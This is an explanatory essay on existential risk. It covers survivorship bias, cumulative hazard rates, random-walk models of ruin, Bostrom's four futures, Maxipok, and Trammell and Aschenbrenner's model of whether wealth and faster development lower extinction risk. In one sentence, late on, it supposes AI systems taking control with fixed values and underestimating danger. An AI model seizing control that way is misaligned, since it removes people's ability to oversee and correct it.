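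Neither figure is very reliable. They differ by a factor of twelve, and the largest war in Clauset's data killed only about 0.2% as many people as the extrapolation requires. The curve may greatly overstate the risk of extinction, because wars usually stop when one side gives up, long before everyone is dead, and some people live far from any battlefield. But an engineered virus could keep killing after the fighting stopped, and the curve contains no information about that.

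Survivors always look back on a past without an extinction, just as they have only seen safe draws from Bostrom's urn. If a thousand safe planets each face a 1% risk of extinction per century, and a thousand dangerous ones each face a 50% risk, about 951 of the safe planets and 31 of the dangerous ones will still have inhabitants after five centuries.

One could argue that the historians on these planets cannot infer from a safe past which kind they live on, since they all have one. One could also argue that they should be reassured, because 97% of the surviving planets are safe. The disagreement is about whether a historian should count her own existence as evidence that her planet is safe or take it for granted.

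Even the reassuring view gives limited comfort about dangers as new as engineered viruses, because half of the planets that became dangerous only in the last century would still have inhabitants.

Smaller disasters and near misses are more informative, because people survive to record them. But estimating a probability from a near miss requires judging how close it came to disaster. The crisis aboard B-59 was much less dangerous if Arkhipov would have refused to fire the torpedo 99 times out of 100 than if he would have refused half the time. We can't work out how often he would have refused from the one time he did.

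## How repeated risks add up over time

Good periods can make up for ordinary setbacks but not for extinction, so the size of the ups and downs matters much more when extinction is possible.

Suppose 1,000 societies each start 20 points above the level at which they would collapse, and each gains or loses one point a year with equal probability. After a century, about 28 of them will be at or below that level. About 18 others will have reached it earlier and climbed back. If collapse is permanent, those 18 can't recover, so about 46 societies are lost rather than 28.

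If the yearly step doubles to two points, the number of societies lost rises from 46 to about 320 out of 1,000. The average over all 1,000 does not change, because the survivors' larger gains exactly balance the losses.

### Cumulative risk

The chances of surviving successive centuries multiply, as in the earlier example of a 2% hazard, and so do the chances for shorter periods. If the hazard rate is δ a year, the chance of catastrophe in a small fraction 1/*n* of a year is about δ/*n*, and the chance of surviving the whole year is (1 − δ/*n*)ⁿ. As *n* grows, this approaches e^(−δ), where e is about 2.718. Multiplying such terms for successive years adds their exponents, so:

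chance of survival = e^(−cumulative risk)

*Cumulative risk* is the sum of the hazard rates over a period. If the rate changes continuously, cumulative risk is the area under the hazard rate curve.

If the hazard stays at 0.1% a year, cumulative risk (the sum of the yearly hazards) reaches 1 after 1,000 years, and the chance of survival is e^(−1), or about 37%. After 10,000 years, the chance of survival is about 0.005%, and it keeps falling towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a society can survive indefinitely only if its cumulative risk is finite.

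A falling hazard rate is not always enough. In every row of the table, the first century's hazard is 0.1, which means a 9.5% chance of catastrophe in that century.

| Hazard rate in successive centuries | Survival after 100 centuries | After 10,000 centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 every century | 0.005% | Almost 0% | 0% |
| 0.1, then 0.1/2, 0.1/3, 0.1/4 and so on | 60% | 38% | 0% |
| 0.1, 0.05, 0.025 and so on, halving each time | 82% | 82% | 82% |
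| The same, but never below 0.001 | 75% | 0.004% | 0% |

In the third row, the hazards add up to 0.2, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−0.2), or about 82%. The hazards in the second row also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their sum grows without limit. The last row shows how much a small permanent danger matters over long periods. The last three rows have the same hazard rates for the first two centuries, so people living then could not tell from those rates which future they were in.

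Trammell and Aschenbrenner count only catastrophes that people cause, so "for ever" needs a qualification. A society that avoids all human-caused catastrophes will still eventually die out in a natural one, unless it learns to prevent those too.

Nobody knows the true hazard rate, and using a single average can make long-term survival look less likely than it is. Suppose the rate is equally likely to be zero or 0.2% a year. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years rises from 37% to 57%, and the chance of surviving indefinitely rises from zero to 50%. Over very long periods, almost all of the chance of survival comes from the possibility that the danger eventually ends.

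### A random walk above disaster

Hazard rates suit dangers that strike without warning. A society might also decline gradually through a run of bad luck, and the usual model for this is a random walk. It has three quantities:

- *x*, the starting distance from disaster
- μ (mu), the *drift*, or average gain per year
- σ (sigma), the *volatility*, or standard deviation of the yearly change

If the drift is positive, the chance of ever reaching disaster is:

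exp(−2μ*x*/σ²)

Here exp(*y*) means e to the power *y*. If the drift is zero or negative, disaster is certain to happen eventually.

The formula is exponential because a walk moving in tiny steps has to fall 10 points before it can fall 20. The second fall of 10 is as likely as the first and independent of it, so the chance of ever falling 20 points is the square of the chance of ever falling 10. Only an exponential, e^(−γ*x*), follows this pattern at every distance.

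The second observation determines γ (gamma). The chance of ruin rises and falls with luck, but its average change must be zero, or today's figure would be wrong. Drift lowers the chance of ruin at a rate of γμ times its current value, while volatility raises it at γ²σ²/2 times its current value, because a step towards disaster raises the chance more than an equal step away lowers it. The two effects cancel when γ is 2μ/σ².

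The table uses the earlier welfare scale, with 0 for extinction and a starting level of 100.

| Case | μ | σ | *x* | 2μ*x*/σ² | Chance of ever reaching 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 10 | 100 | 4 | 1.8% |
| Volatility doubles | 2 | 20 | 100 | 1 | 37% |
| Drift and volatility double | 4 | 20 | 100 | 2 | 13.5% |
| All three double | 4 | 20 | 200 | 4 | 1.8% |

The last case is the first one measured in half-points. The third is closest to the claim that technology brings both larger gains and larger losses. Growth is twice as fast as in the first case, but ruin is more than seven times as likely because the starting point is no further from disaster. With the same starting point, the drift would have to be four times its value in the first case to bring the risk back to 1.8%.

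*Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) gives the example of an animal population that starts at a hundred times the size that counts as extinct. The population has a one-in-10,000 chance of ever falling to that size, and about two-thirds of that risk comes in the first fifty years. Populations that survive those years have usually grown far above the threshold, so their hazard rate falls towards zero and their cumulative risk stays below 100%, even if no one takes precautions.

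### Insurers and endangered species

An insurance company collects premiums steadily and pays claims at random times. *Rate of Convergence of the Probability of Ruin in the Cramér-Lundberg Model* (Cohen and Young, 2019) shows how the chance that the company's reserves ever run out approaches the random-walk formula as claims become smaller and more frequent. If premiums do not exceed expected claims, the reserves are certain to run out eventually.

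Suppose premiums exceed expected claims by 10% and the reserves equal 40 average claims. The random-walk formula gives a 1.8% chance of ruin. If claim sizes follow an exponential distribution, with many small claims and few large ones, the exact chance is 2.4%. If those claims become a hundred times as frequent and a tenth as large, while the average profit stays the same, the exact chance is 1.9%.

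Biologists use the same mathematics to study endangered species. *Estimation of growth and extinction parameters for endangered species* (Dennis, Munholland and Scott, 1991) notes that a species whose numbers grow on average can still become endangered by chance. Forecasters usually estimate the risk of *quasi-extinction*, a fall below some chosen threshold. *A statistical approach to quasi-extinction forecasting* (Holmes, Sabo and colleagues) explains that other dangers, such as the chance deaths of individual animals, dominate in very small populations.

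Animal populations grow by percentages, so the random walk describes the logarithm of their size. This makes volatility (σ) more harmful, because a population that loses 50% has to grow by 100% to recover. If the expected population size grows at a rate *r*, the drift of the logarithm is only *r* − σ²/2.

A population with an expected growth rate of 2% a year and a volatility of 10%, starting at a hundred times the extinction threshold, has a drift of 1.5% and a one-in-a-million chance of ever going extinct. If volatility doubles to 20%, the drift falls to zero and extinction is certain. The expected population still grows by 2% a year, but only because a few lucky populations become enormous. Economies also grow by percentages, so this version is probably more realistic for a civilisation than the one with points.

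Real populations also run out of food or space. Lande (1993), in *Risks of Population Extinction from Demographic and Environmental Stochasticity and Random Catastrophes*, adds a ceiling on population size. Extinction then becomes certain even if the drift is positive, because the population can never get far enough away from the threshold, but it may take a very long time. If the population above starts at its ceiling, Lande's formulas give an average time to extinction of about 22 million years at 10% volatility and about 530 years at 20%.

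Biologists disagree about how well such risks can be estimated from short records. Fieberg and Ellner, whose work Hakoyama discusses, concluded that forecasts are reliable for only 10% to 20% of the length of the record, so a forecast for the next century would need at least 500 years of data. Hakoyama finds this too pessimistic when the risk is very low or very high. For example, two 64-year records of Japanese eel catches are enough to show that the species' extinction risk is far below the level that would by itself classify it as threatened. The eel is officially listed as endangered because its numbers have declined.

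### Sudden jumps

It is unclear how to measure a civilisation's distance from extinction. Income is a poor measure, since an engineered virus might kill rich people as easily as poor ones. Unlike eels, people can also foresee danger and change course, so the drift and volatility may change.

The most serious problem with the ruin formula is that it assumes civilisation would pass through every level on the way down, when it could fall all the way in one step. A nuclear war, for example, would skip most of the levels.

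Insurers face this problem with hurricanes and earthquakes. *Catastrophe Risk and Insurer Solvency* (Powers and Ren, 2003) compares two insurers with reserves of $100 million and $200 million. If both face only small, frequent losses, their chances of ruin are 37% and 13.5%. If they instead insure only rare catastrophes that cost them $1 billion each on average, and charge three times the expected cost, the paper's formula puts their chances of ruin at 31% and 29%. Doubling the reserves hardly helps because a typical loss would wipe out either company. As losses grow larger, both chances approach one in three.

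The switch makes the weaker insurer slightly safer, because that insurer was already in danger and the new business is very profitable. The switch more than doubles the risk for the stronger insurer.

Lande models catastrophes that kill a fixed share of a population. If 90% of the animals die, the natural logarithm of the population's size falls by 2.3. If such a catastrophe happens once a century on average, it lowers the average annual growth rate by 2.3 percentage points, so a population that grows by less than 2.3% a year between catastrophes will shrink in the long run. If a catastrophe kills every animal, the population cannot recover, however fast it grew before.

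The calculation has to include dangers of that kind as a hazard rate. Even the society with only a 1.8% chance of drifting into disaster will eventually die out if it also faces a constant 0.1% yearly chance of sudden destruction. Greater wealth reduces this danger only if it lowers that yearly chance.

### Bostrom's four futures

Bostrom described four possible futures for humanity in 2009, and extinction is the only one that nobody can leave. He argued that the two middle ones, repeated collapse and a permanent plateau, become less likely over time, mostly because risk accumulates.

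Endless collapse and recovery would need a cause strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation, including those that had learned from earlier collapses, but never strong enough to kill everyone. Suppose that each cycle carries a 1% chance of extinction and a 4% chance that civilisation breaks through to a posthuman condition. The chance that the pattern is still going is about 8% after 50 cycles and 0.6% after 100. Over enough cycles, one of the two endings becomes almost certain. How likely each one is depends entirely on the assumed rates, which here give an 80% chance that the breakthrough comes first and a 20% chance that extinction does.

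A plateau would require something to stop technology from developing much further, and Bostrom sees no physical law that would. Difficulty alone would probably only delay progress, as long as people could divide the work into manageable steps. Some technologies might be too complex to build by trial and error, but this would cause a plateau only if it were true of every route to a posthuman condition, whether through biology, nanotechnology or machine intelligence.

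People might also decide to stop, but the decision would have to bind every country and underground group for tens of thousands of years. Enforcing it might take worldwide surveillance or mind control, which could change human life so much that the result would count as posthuman anyway.

Bostrom still considers a plateau more likely to last than repeated collapse, because a plateau could be completely static. For example, a stable government with great powers of surveillance might preserve things as they are. The condition for long-run survival also applies to such a government. If its chance of losing power halved each century, as in the third row of the hazard table, it could have an 82% chance of ruling indefinitely. Bostrom's argument requires the chance of leaving the middle range not to shrink this quickly, which is plausible for a cycle of collapses but less so for a regime that keeps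 getting better at staying in power.

The regime would also have to avoid extinction. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, so a society that stops developing keeps the same hazard rate and is certain to die out eventually. A lasting plateau would need a way to become safer without new technology. Hazards might also fall as technology advances, and Bostrom mentions superintelligent planning and self-sufficient space colonies as possible reasons.

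A posthuman future might not be permanent, since civilisation could fall back to something like the present human condition, and it might not be good. Bostrom's argument supports a future at one extreme of capability or the other, but it doesn't show that the future will be either very good or worthless.

### The value of what survives

Bostrom's rule of thumb, *Maxipok*, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption that would justify this rule *Dichotomy*, a stricter version of Bostrom's suggestion that likely futures are either very good or very bad. Under Dichotomy, the distribution of the future's value has two separate humps, one near zero and one very high, and nothing people do can put the future between them.

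The essay gives an example in which the maxipok rule goes wrong. In it, terrorists will soon be able to kill everyone, and a strong world government would lower the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. But the government would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5%. If survival without the government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without it and 95 with it. Someone following maxipok would still choose the government, because it makes survival more likely.

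One defence of Dichotomy is Bostrom's idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would keep improving until they were close to the best possible. The essay replies that a dictator might discover what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. People with vast wealth might also spend it on the wrong ideals, such as building endless temples to a favourite god.

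Another defence is that value has an upper limit, which almost any flourishing civilisation would come close to. But if badness has no similar limit, bad futures could still differ enormously. About 10²² star systems are within reach. According to the essay, if a happy civilisation around one star is already near the upper limit, even a one-in-10²² chance that all of these systems become places of suffering could outweigh everything good about human survival.

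The essay gives the most weight to the defence that the best use of resources may be thousands of times better than ordinary ones, which would make any future that missed it nearly worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin, and the essay takes no position on whether the claim is true. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that the best experiences may be far better than the rest. But perceived brightness, loudness and weight rise only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may do the same.

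Even if that defence is right, the earlier point about groups dividing the future still applies. If those who wanted to make the best use of the stars controlled a third of them, the future would have about a third of its possible value. This objection is probably the most convincing, because it doesn't depend on any particular theory of value.

 

Uncertainty also weakens the case for Dichotomy. Averaging a two-humped distribution with an evenly spread one puts a good deal of probability in the middle. According to the essay, this argument is too quick, because the two-humped view might deserve more weight if much more is at stake when it is true. But the same reasoning would give still more weight to views with even higher stakes, however unlikely they were, with no obvious place to stop.

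The dispute matters a lot in practice if surviving futures usually fall far short of the best. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of survival and surviving futures are worth on average 10% of the best possible future, the figure at the top of MacAskill's range. The expected value of the future is then 8% of the best possible. Eliminating every existential risk would raise it to 10%, while doubling the average value of surviving futures would raise it to 16%. These figures don't account for how hard each would be to achieve.

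Maxipok could also be defended without assuming a distribution of outcomes with two peaks, if only extinction has permanent effects and the influence of every dictatorship, constitution and moral movement eventually fades. The essay argues in response that advanced AI systems could enforce a constitution indefinitely, and that the first groups to settle distant star systems might be able to hold them against any attacker. Middling futures could then be as irreversible as extinction. According to the essay, a lasting outcome of this kind is at least as likely as extinction this century, but it gives no calculation for either.

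## Whether the danger peaks and then falls

A civilisation can survive indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite. The time-of-perils hypothesis predicts such a fall. It makes three claims:

1. Existential risk was low in the past.
2. It is high now.
3. It will become very low and remain so.

The philosopher David Thorstad shows in *High risk, low reward* that the timing and depth of the fall matter a great deal. In his model, a period of high risk is followed by a permanent period of lower risk. The table shows how many more centuries humanity would last on average, according to his formula, if the risk starts at 20% a century.

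| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 65 | 641 | 6,401 |
| 10 centuries | 14 | 111 | 1,077 |
| 50 centuries | 4 | 4 | 4 |

If the risk stayed at 20% forever, the average would also be four centuries. A fall in the risk after fifty centuries would make almost no difference, because humanity would almost certainly be extinct by then.

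### Two million years of survival

An estimate that adds up the natural risks to humanity, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes, may leave some out. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) avoided this problem by reasoning from how long humans have survived. They assumed a constant extinction rate, so a longer record of survival is stronger evidence against a high rate.

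| Record | Yearly rate that gives a 10% chance of surviving so long | Yearly rate that gives a one-in-a-million chance |
|---|---|---|
| *Homo sapiens*, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The often-quoted bound of one in 870,000 thus combines the longer record with the less strict standard of evidence. It doesn't mean that the true rate has a 90% chance of being lower, because that chance also depends on how plausible each rate was beforehand. The longer record may also make our risk look lower than it is, because several species of the genus, including the Neanderthals, died out during those two million years.

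Such a record might be misleading because only survivors can look back on it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this by modelling how long a species takes to become able to study its own past. If extinction were common and this ability arose by chance, most species that acquired it would have done so unusually early and would see a short record, unlike the long one humans see. In the simplest model, correcting for survivorship bias loosens the bounds by at most about a factor of two.

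The correction fails if the ability always takes nearly 200,000 years to develop, since every observer would then see a long record no matter how dangerous the past had been. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a fixed time implausible because chance affects almost all biological and cultural change.

Even the upper bound of one in 87,000 a year is only about 0.1% a century, so the claim that risk was low in the past is well supported.

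### Estimates of the present risk

The same method can show almost nothing about new dangers. If the risk of extinction had been 1% a year since 1945, humanity would still have had a 44% chance of reaching 2026.

Estimates of the present risk therefore rest mostly on judgement. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, with about 10 percentage points from AI and about 3 from engineered pandemics. Thorstad also cites a 2008 Oxford conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 0.1% a year, or about 10% a century, from the Stern Review, a 2007 British report on the economics of climate change.

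A more recent estimate comes from a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which the economist and politician Andrew Leigh describes in his lecture *The economics of human extinction* (Australian Treasury, 2026). The survey had three differently worded questions about the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer to each was either 5% or 10%.

These figures look fairly consistent, but they cover different events and periods, and many respondents had probably heard the same arguments. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe may also be more worried than most. Leigh contrasts such estimates with the yearly chance of a house fire, about 1 in 300, which insurers can calculate from long records. No comparable record exists for engineered pandemics or advanced AI.

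There are also reasons to think extinction is difficult to cause. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, notes that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone across the wide range of environments where people live, despite their ability to learn about the threat and respond. But the review also says that new technology will probably make even more devastating weapons possible.

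Concluding that risk has risen takes much less evidence than concluding that it is one in six. A natural risk of one in 870,000 a year is about one in 8,700 a century, so even a 1% risk this century would be 87 times the natural risk. The risk has very probably risen a great deal, but nobody has good evidence that it is close to 20% rather than 2%.

### How wealth could reduce the risk

If new technology has made the present dangerous, we might expect newer technology to make the future more dangerous. Thorstad argues that anyone who expects the danger to fall has to explain what will reverse the trend.

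Some economists think that pollution rises as a country industrialises, then falls once people are rich enough to care more about clean air than about extra goods. They call this pattern an *environmental Kuznets curve*, after the economist Simon Kuznets. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe conditions under which existential risk would follow a similar curve.

In their model, *A* is the level of technology and also the most that people could consume. An imaginary planner, who decides for the whole world, chooses *x*, the share of possible consumption that people keep. They give up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by going without goods that depend on risky technology. Consumption, *C*, is therefore *A* times *x*, and the hazard rate is:

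δ = constant × *A*^α × *x*^β

The exponent α is positive, so better technology raises the hazard if people keep the same share. But β is larger than α, so people can become safer without becoming poorer. Suppose α is 1 and β is 2, as in the paper's simulation, and technology doubles. The table compares the results with those before the doubling, when people kept everything.

| Share kept | Consumption | Hazard rate |
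|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2 times as high | 2 times as high |
| 71% | 1.4 times as high | Unchanged |
| 60% | 1.2 times as high | 0.72 times as high |
| 50% | Unchanged | Half as high |

By keeping 60%, people can consume 20% more than before and lower the hazard by 28%. If β were no larger than α, they could not lower the hazard without consuming less.

Whether they would choose to do so depends on how much they value extra consumption. The planner measures welfare as (*C*^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ), where *C* is consumption and a higher γ means extra consumption loses value more quickly as *C* rises. When γ is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm and every doubling of consumption is worth the same. When γ is 1.5, a doubling is worth half as much to people who already have four times as much.

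Suppose the planner lets people keep 1% more. Their welfare rises by about 1% of *C*^(1−γ). The hazard rises by about β%, which costs β% of δ*v*, where *v* is the value of the future if humanity survives. The best policy makes the gain equal to the cost, so *C*^(1−γ) = βδ*v*, or:

δ = *C*^(1−γ) / (β*v*)

At first, people are poor and the hazard is low. Extra consumption is worth more than the safety it costs even when they keep everything, so they spend nothing on safety and the hazard rises with technology. Once they are rich enough, the formula applies. What happens next depends on γ:

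- **γ above 1:** *C*^(1−γ) falls towards zero as people grow richer, while *v* approaches a ceiling. The hazard falls exponentially, and humanity may survive indefinitely.
- **γ equal to 1:** *C*^(1−γ) stays at 1 while *v* grows steadily. The hazard falls roughly in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is time. This is too slow, and catastrophe is certain to happen eventually.
- **γ below 1:** *C*^(1−γ) and *v* grow at the same rate in the long run. The hazard settles at a constant level, and catastrophe is again certain.

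Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite several economic studies as evidence that γ is above 1, and they use 1.5 in their simulation. In the simulation, the hazard rate is 0.1% a year today and peaks at just under 0.18% about 25 years from now. The chance that humans never cause an existential catastrophe is about 65%. They chose some of the values to make the curve easy to see, so these figures are not a forecast.

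In the simulation, the hazard falls slowly after its peak. The long-run decline is only 0.4% a year, so the hazard takes about 170 years to halve, and well over a thousand years to fall to one in 870,000 a year. More than nine-tenths of the cumulative risk still to come lies after the peak. Two centuries after the peak, people give up more than nine-tenths of what they could consume for the sake of safety, although they still grow richer because technology improves even faster.

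Safety may be much cheaper than this. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use Shulman and Thornley's estimates of the cost of preventing catastrophes to calculate that β is at least 87. On those estimates, spending $400 billion over ten years, about 0.06% of world consumption, would lower existential risk by at least 5%. If β is 87 and nothing else in the simulation changes, the hazard eventually falls by almost 1% a year, while the share people keep shrinks by only 0.03% a year. But the first 5% of risk may be the easiest to remove, and the calculation doesn't test whether β would stay that high.

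### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad considers the wealth argument one of the best for the time-of-perils hypothesis, but he criticises an earlier version of the model that Aschenbrenner wrote alone. In that version, one sector of the economy produces consumer goods, another produces safety, and the hazard depends on the output of both. The hazard is not guaranteed to fall even in that version, and Aschenbrenner warns in his 2019 draft that catastrophe may be unavoidable if the hazard grows fast enough with the size of the economy.

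His first objection is that consumption doesn't cause the worst risks. Burning more fuel warms the climate, but the dangers from AI and engineered viruses come mainly from advances in technology. So a result about the output of consumer goods may not hold for technology, which helps produce both consumer goods and safety.

*Existential risk and growth deep dive 3*, an online essay about the model, replies that knowledge does no direct damage until someone uses it. A civilisation could know how to make nuclear weapons and never build any. This reply works better for bombs than for viruses, since a dangerous virus could escape from the laboratory studying it. The essay also questions whether nuclear weapons resemble consumer goods.

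Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in a footnote that they believe their newer model is "robust to this criticism". They give no reason there, but the hazard in the newer model depends directly on technology, which answers the complaint about consumption.

It doesn't settle whether enough spending can make people safe. Thorstad's example is an asteroid on course for the earth. People could stockpile food, but to be fully safe they would need a way to deflect the asteroid, and someone could use the same technology to steer one towards the earth. Ord thinks developing this technology would probably increase the overall risk.

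The newer model excludes this problem by assuming that the hazard falls to zero as people devote everything to safety. The more general version in the paper's appendix includes the same assumption. If even a small constant danger remained however much people spent on safety, catastrophe would eventually be certain.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that real governments don't behave like the planner. Safety from extinction is a *global public good*, meaning everyone benefits no matter who pays for it, so each country has a reason to leave the cost to others. Politicians who face an election every few years also have little reason to protect people in the distant future.

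In the model, the hazard can still fall whatever constant rate the planner uses to discount future welfare, which partly answers the point about the distant future. The problem of countries acting separately is harder. I made a rough calculation, using the simulation's other values, for a planner who counts only the people of one country with 5% of the world's population. The hazard would still follow a Kuznets curve, but the peak would come about a century later and be several times as high, and the chance of long-run survival would drop from 65% to a few per cent.

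Rivalry makes the problem worse, because rich countries may keep building weapons for fear of falling behind. A planner for the whole world would have no reason to build nuclear weapons to threaten part of it.

Actual spending also seems far below what the planner would choose. The Australian Treasury lecture cites work by the economist Charles Jones on the existential risk from AI. In some versions of his model, spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce this risk is worthwhile even for people who place no value on future generations. In his main version, the figure is above 8%. Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million specifically on reducing existential risk in 2020, or roughly one millionth of its consumption. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort because it leaves out the cost of regulation and much of the work on smaller disasters. They also accept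 that lasting policy failures could overturn their results.

### Other reasons the danger might fall

Protective technology might catch up even if people didn't become more willing to pay for it. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner give technological solutions as a second way for progress to lower risk, alongside greater wealth. According to the Australian Treasury lecture, better detection has already reduced the danger from asteroids and supervolcanoes. Detection is hard to turn into a weapon, unlike asteroid deflection. Rapid diagnosis and wastewater monitoring could similarly reveal a new disease early. But such defences would have to work against future pathogens as well as present ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that defenders may eventually gain the advantage, but this depends on conditions that pathogens may not meet.

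Wiser institutions could also help. Ord hopes that humanity will acquire virtues such as unity and patience as it matures. Thorstad replies that unity would not do enough, because a country with 5% of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it cared equally about everyone. But the rough calculation above suggests that a factor of twenty could matter enormously, and unity would also reduce the rivalry that leads countries to build dangerous weapons. Thorstad's doubts about patience are more convincing. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations may help, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they were.

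Settling other planets would protect humanity from a disaster that struck only one of them, but not from shared dangers, such as a hostile AI or an engineered virus that could travel between planets. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but people are unlikely to build them for many millennia. Thorstad points out that settlement helps most against natural disasters, which Ord thinks have only a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century.

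Advanced AI might reduce the risk much sooner, by detecting threats, developing defences and enforcing agreements. Part of the danger from AI may also be a *transition risk*, which people face while developing a technology until they have done so safely. Thorstad leaves the AI argument aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. That is a large gap in his case, since AI could in principle end the danger quickly and permanently.

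But AI is also the largest source of risk in Ord's estimate. To end the danger, AI systems would have to pursue acceptable goals, prevent others from building harmful systems, and keep doing both indefinitely. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, warn that a lack of coordination could prevent the fall in risk that the wealth argument predicts. If AI systems take control and their values become fixed before anyone recognises a danger, the systems may also underestimate that danger and fail to act.

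Risk could plausibly fall substantially over the next few centuries, because several of these developments could help reduce it. The claim that risk will become very low and stay low is much less certain. Wealth makes safety measures more affordable, but governments may still not fund them, and any lasting protection would also have to work against inventions nobody has imagined yet.

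## Whether faster development lowers total risk

If the danger will peak and then fall, a society could hurry through the dangerous period or go slowly. Which gives it a better chance of survival depends largely on whether the danger comes from having a technology or from developing it.

*State risk* lasts for as long as a society stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear missiles on alert are an example, since every extra year brings another chance of a launch by mistake. *Transition risk* comes from the step to a new technology and ends when the step is over. The first atomic bomb test is an example. Delaying it from 1945 to 1955 would not have changed whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere, and the wait itself would have carried no risk of ignition.

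### Less time at each level

Trammell and Aschenbrenner begin with state risk alone. They assume that the hazard rate, δ, depends only on the level of technology, *A*, and that technology keeps advancing through every level. Crossing a small range of technology, d*A*, takes a time of d*A* divided by the speed of development. Adding up the risk level by level instead of year by year therefore gives:

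cumulative risk = ∫ δ(*A*) d*t* = ∫ [δ(*A*) / speed] d*A*

Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through one level lowers the risk at that level without changing the risk at any other level.

In the table, a society has to cross three stretches of technology, after which the danger ends. At normal speed, each stretch takes a century.

| Speed | Risk in century 1 | Century 2 | Century 3 | Cumulative risk | Survival |
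|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 82% |
| Double in the middle stretch only | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0.15 | 86% |
| Double throughout | 0.075 | 0.025 | 0 | 0.10 | 90% |

Doubling the speed of development throughout halves the total risk, but it makes the first century more dangerous because the society reaches peak risk sooner. This gives people who care about the distant future a reason to speed development up, though those who care only about their own lifetimes may have a reason to slow it down.

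A realistic acceleration has only a small effect on total risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation of wealth and safety, a sudden ten-year leap in technology raises the chance of long-run survival from 65% to about 65.7%. The leap also has to last, because a boom that takes a society to a more dangerous level of technology and then collapses adds danger without shortening the risky period.

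If state risk is the only risk, acceleration helps even when the peak ahead is very high. For example, if the middle stretch carried a risk of 1.0 instead of 0.1, doubling the speed would raise survival from 33% to 58%. An online discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, includes the objection that acceleration may not help when the peak is that high. That objection applies only if the slower society could use the extra time to become safer, or might never climb the peak at all.

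### Doomed societies and societies that stop

If the hazard rate doesn't fall fast enough to keep cumulative risk finite, the chance of surviving indefinitely is zero. A temporary acceleration doesn't change this, because it removes only a finite amount of risk from an infinite total. Permanently doubling the speed of development doesn't help either, because half of an infinite total is still infinite.

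A society that keeps accelerating might avoid catastrophe. Suppose the hazards per century at successive levels of technology are 0.1, 0.1/2, 0.1/3 and so on. If each level lasts a century, these add up to infinity, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If the first level lasts a century, the second half a century, the third a third of a century and so on, the risks become 0.1, 0.1/4, 0.1/9 and so on. These add up to about 0.16, which gives an 85% chance of survival.

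So in this model acceleration never lowers the chance of surviving indefinitely. Speed helps if the danger will eventually fall, and otherwise catastrophe is certain at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner concede that anyone who thinks technology has made the world more dangerous so far would have to support acceleration on a "blind hope" that the trend reverses.

Faster development can also shorten the future of a society that is doomed eventually. A society that stops developing at a hazard of 0.01% a year lasts 10,000 years on average, while one that continues to a permanent hazard of 1% a year lasts about a century after reaching it. When Aschenbrenner announced his earlier model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* (posting as leopold, 2019), Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours asked whether the expected number of lives matters more than the chance of surviving forever. Aschenbrenner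 replied that worlds with a very long human future are worth far more than any doomed one. That is a reasonable answer for someone who gives those worlds a decent probability, but it means accepting a shorter future in all the others.

Stopping permanently at any risky level of technology makes catastrophe certain eventually, because the hazard rate never falls. Going back would not help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the arrival of biotechnology again. If the world were sent back enough times, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

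Technology can improve steadily but still too slowly to keep cumulative risk finite. With the values used in the simulation, it must grow in proportion to a power of time greater than five. If it grew with the fourth power, society would become richer and safer forever, but its cumulative risk would still be infinite.

The present level of technology may not be risky enough for this to matter. In a comment on leopold's post, riceissa thought the risk would fall close to zero if growth stopped, because nobody would be inventing dangerous things. Starting from Ord's estimates, which put human-caused risk this century at about 19%, riceissa removed AI and unforeseen dangers, lowered the figure for engineered pandemics, and got 0.3% to 4% a century.

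Trammell answered that Ord's figure overstates today's hazard because most of it comes from developments expected later in the century. Trammell guessed that if today's hazard is 1% a century, most of it comes from things that already exist, such as nuclear stockpiles, and halting growth might lower the hazard only to 0.8%.

On any of these figures, a permanent halt would eventually be fatal, but probably not for many centuries. At 4% a century, humanity would have an even chance of lasting 1,700 years, and at 0.3%, about 23,000 years. A ten-year pause at 1% a century would add about 0.1 percentage points to the risk. The argument against stagnation is therefore a weak argument against a pause, particularly if people use the pause to make the next step safer.

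### Safety on a fixed calendar

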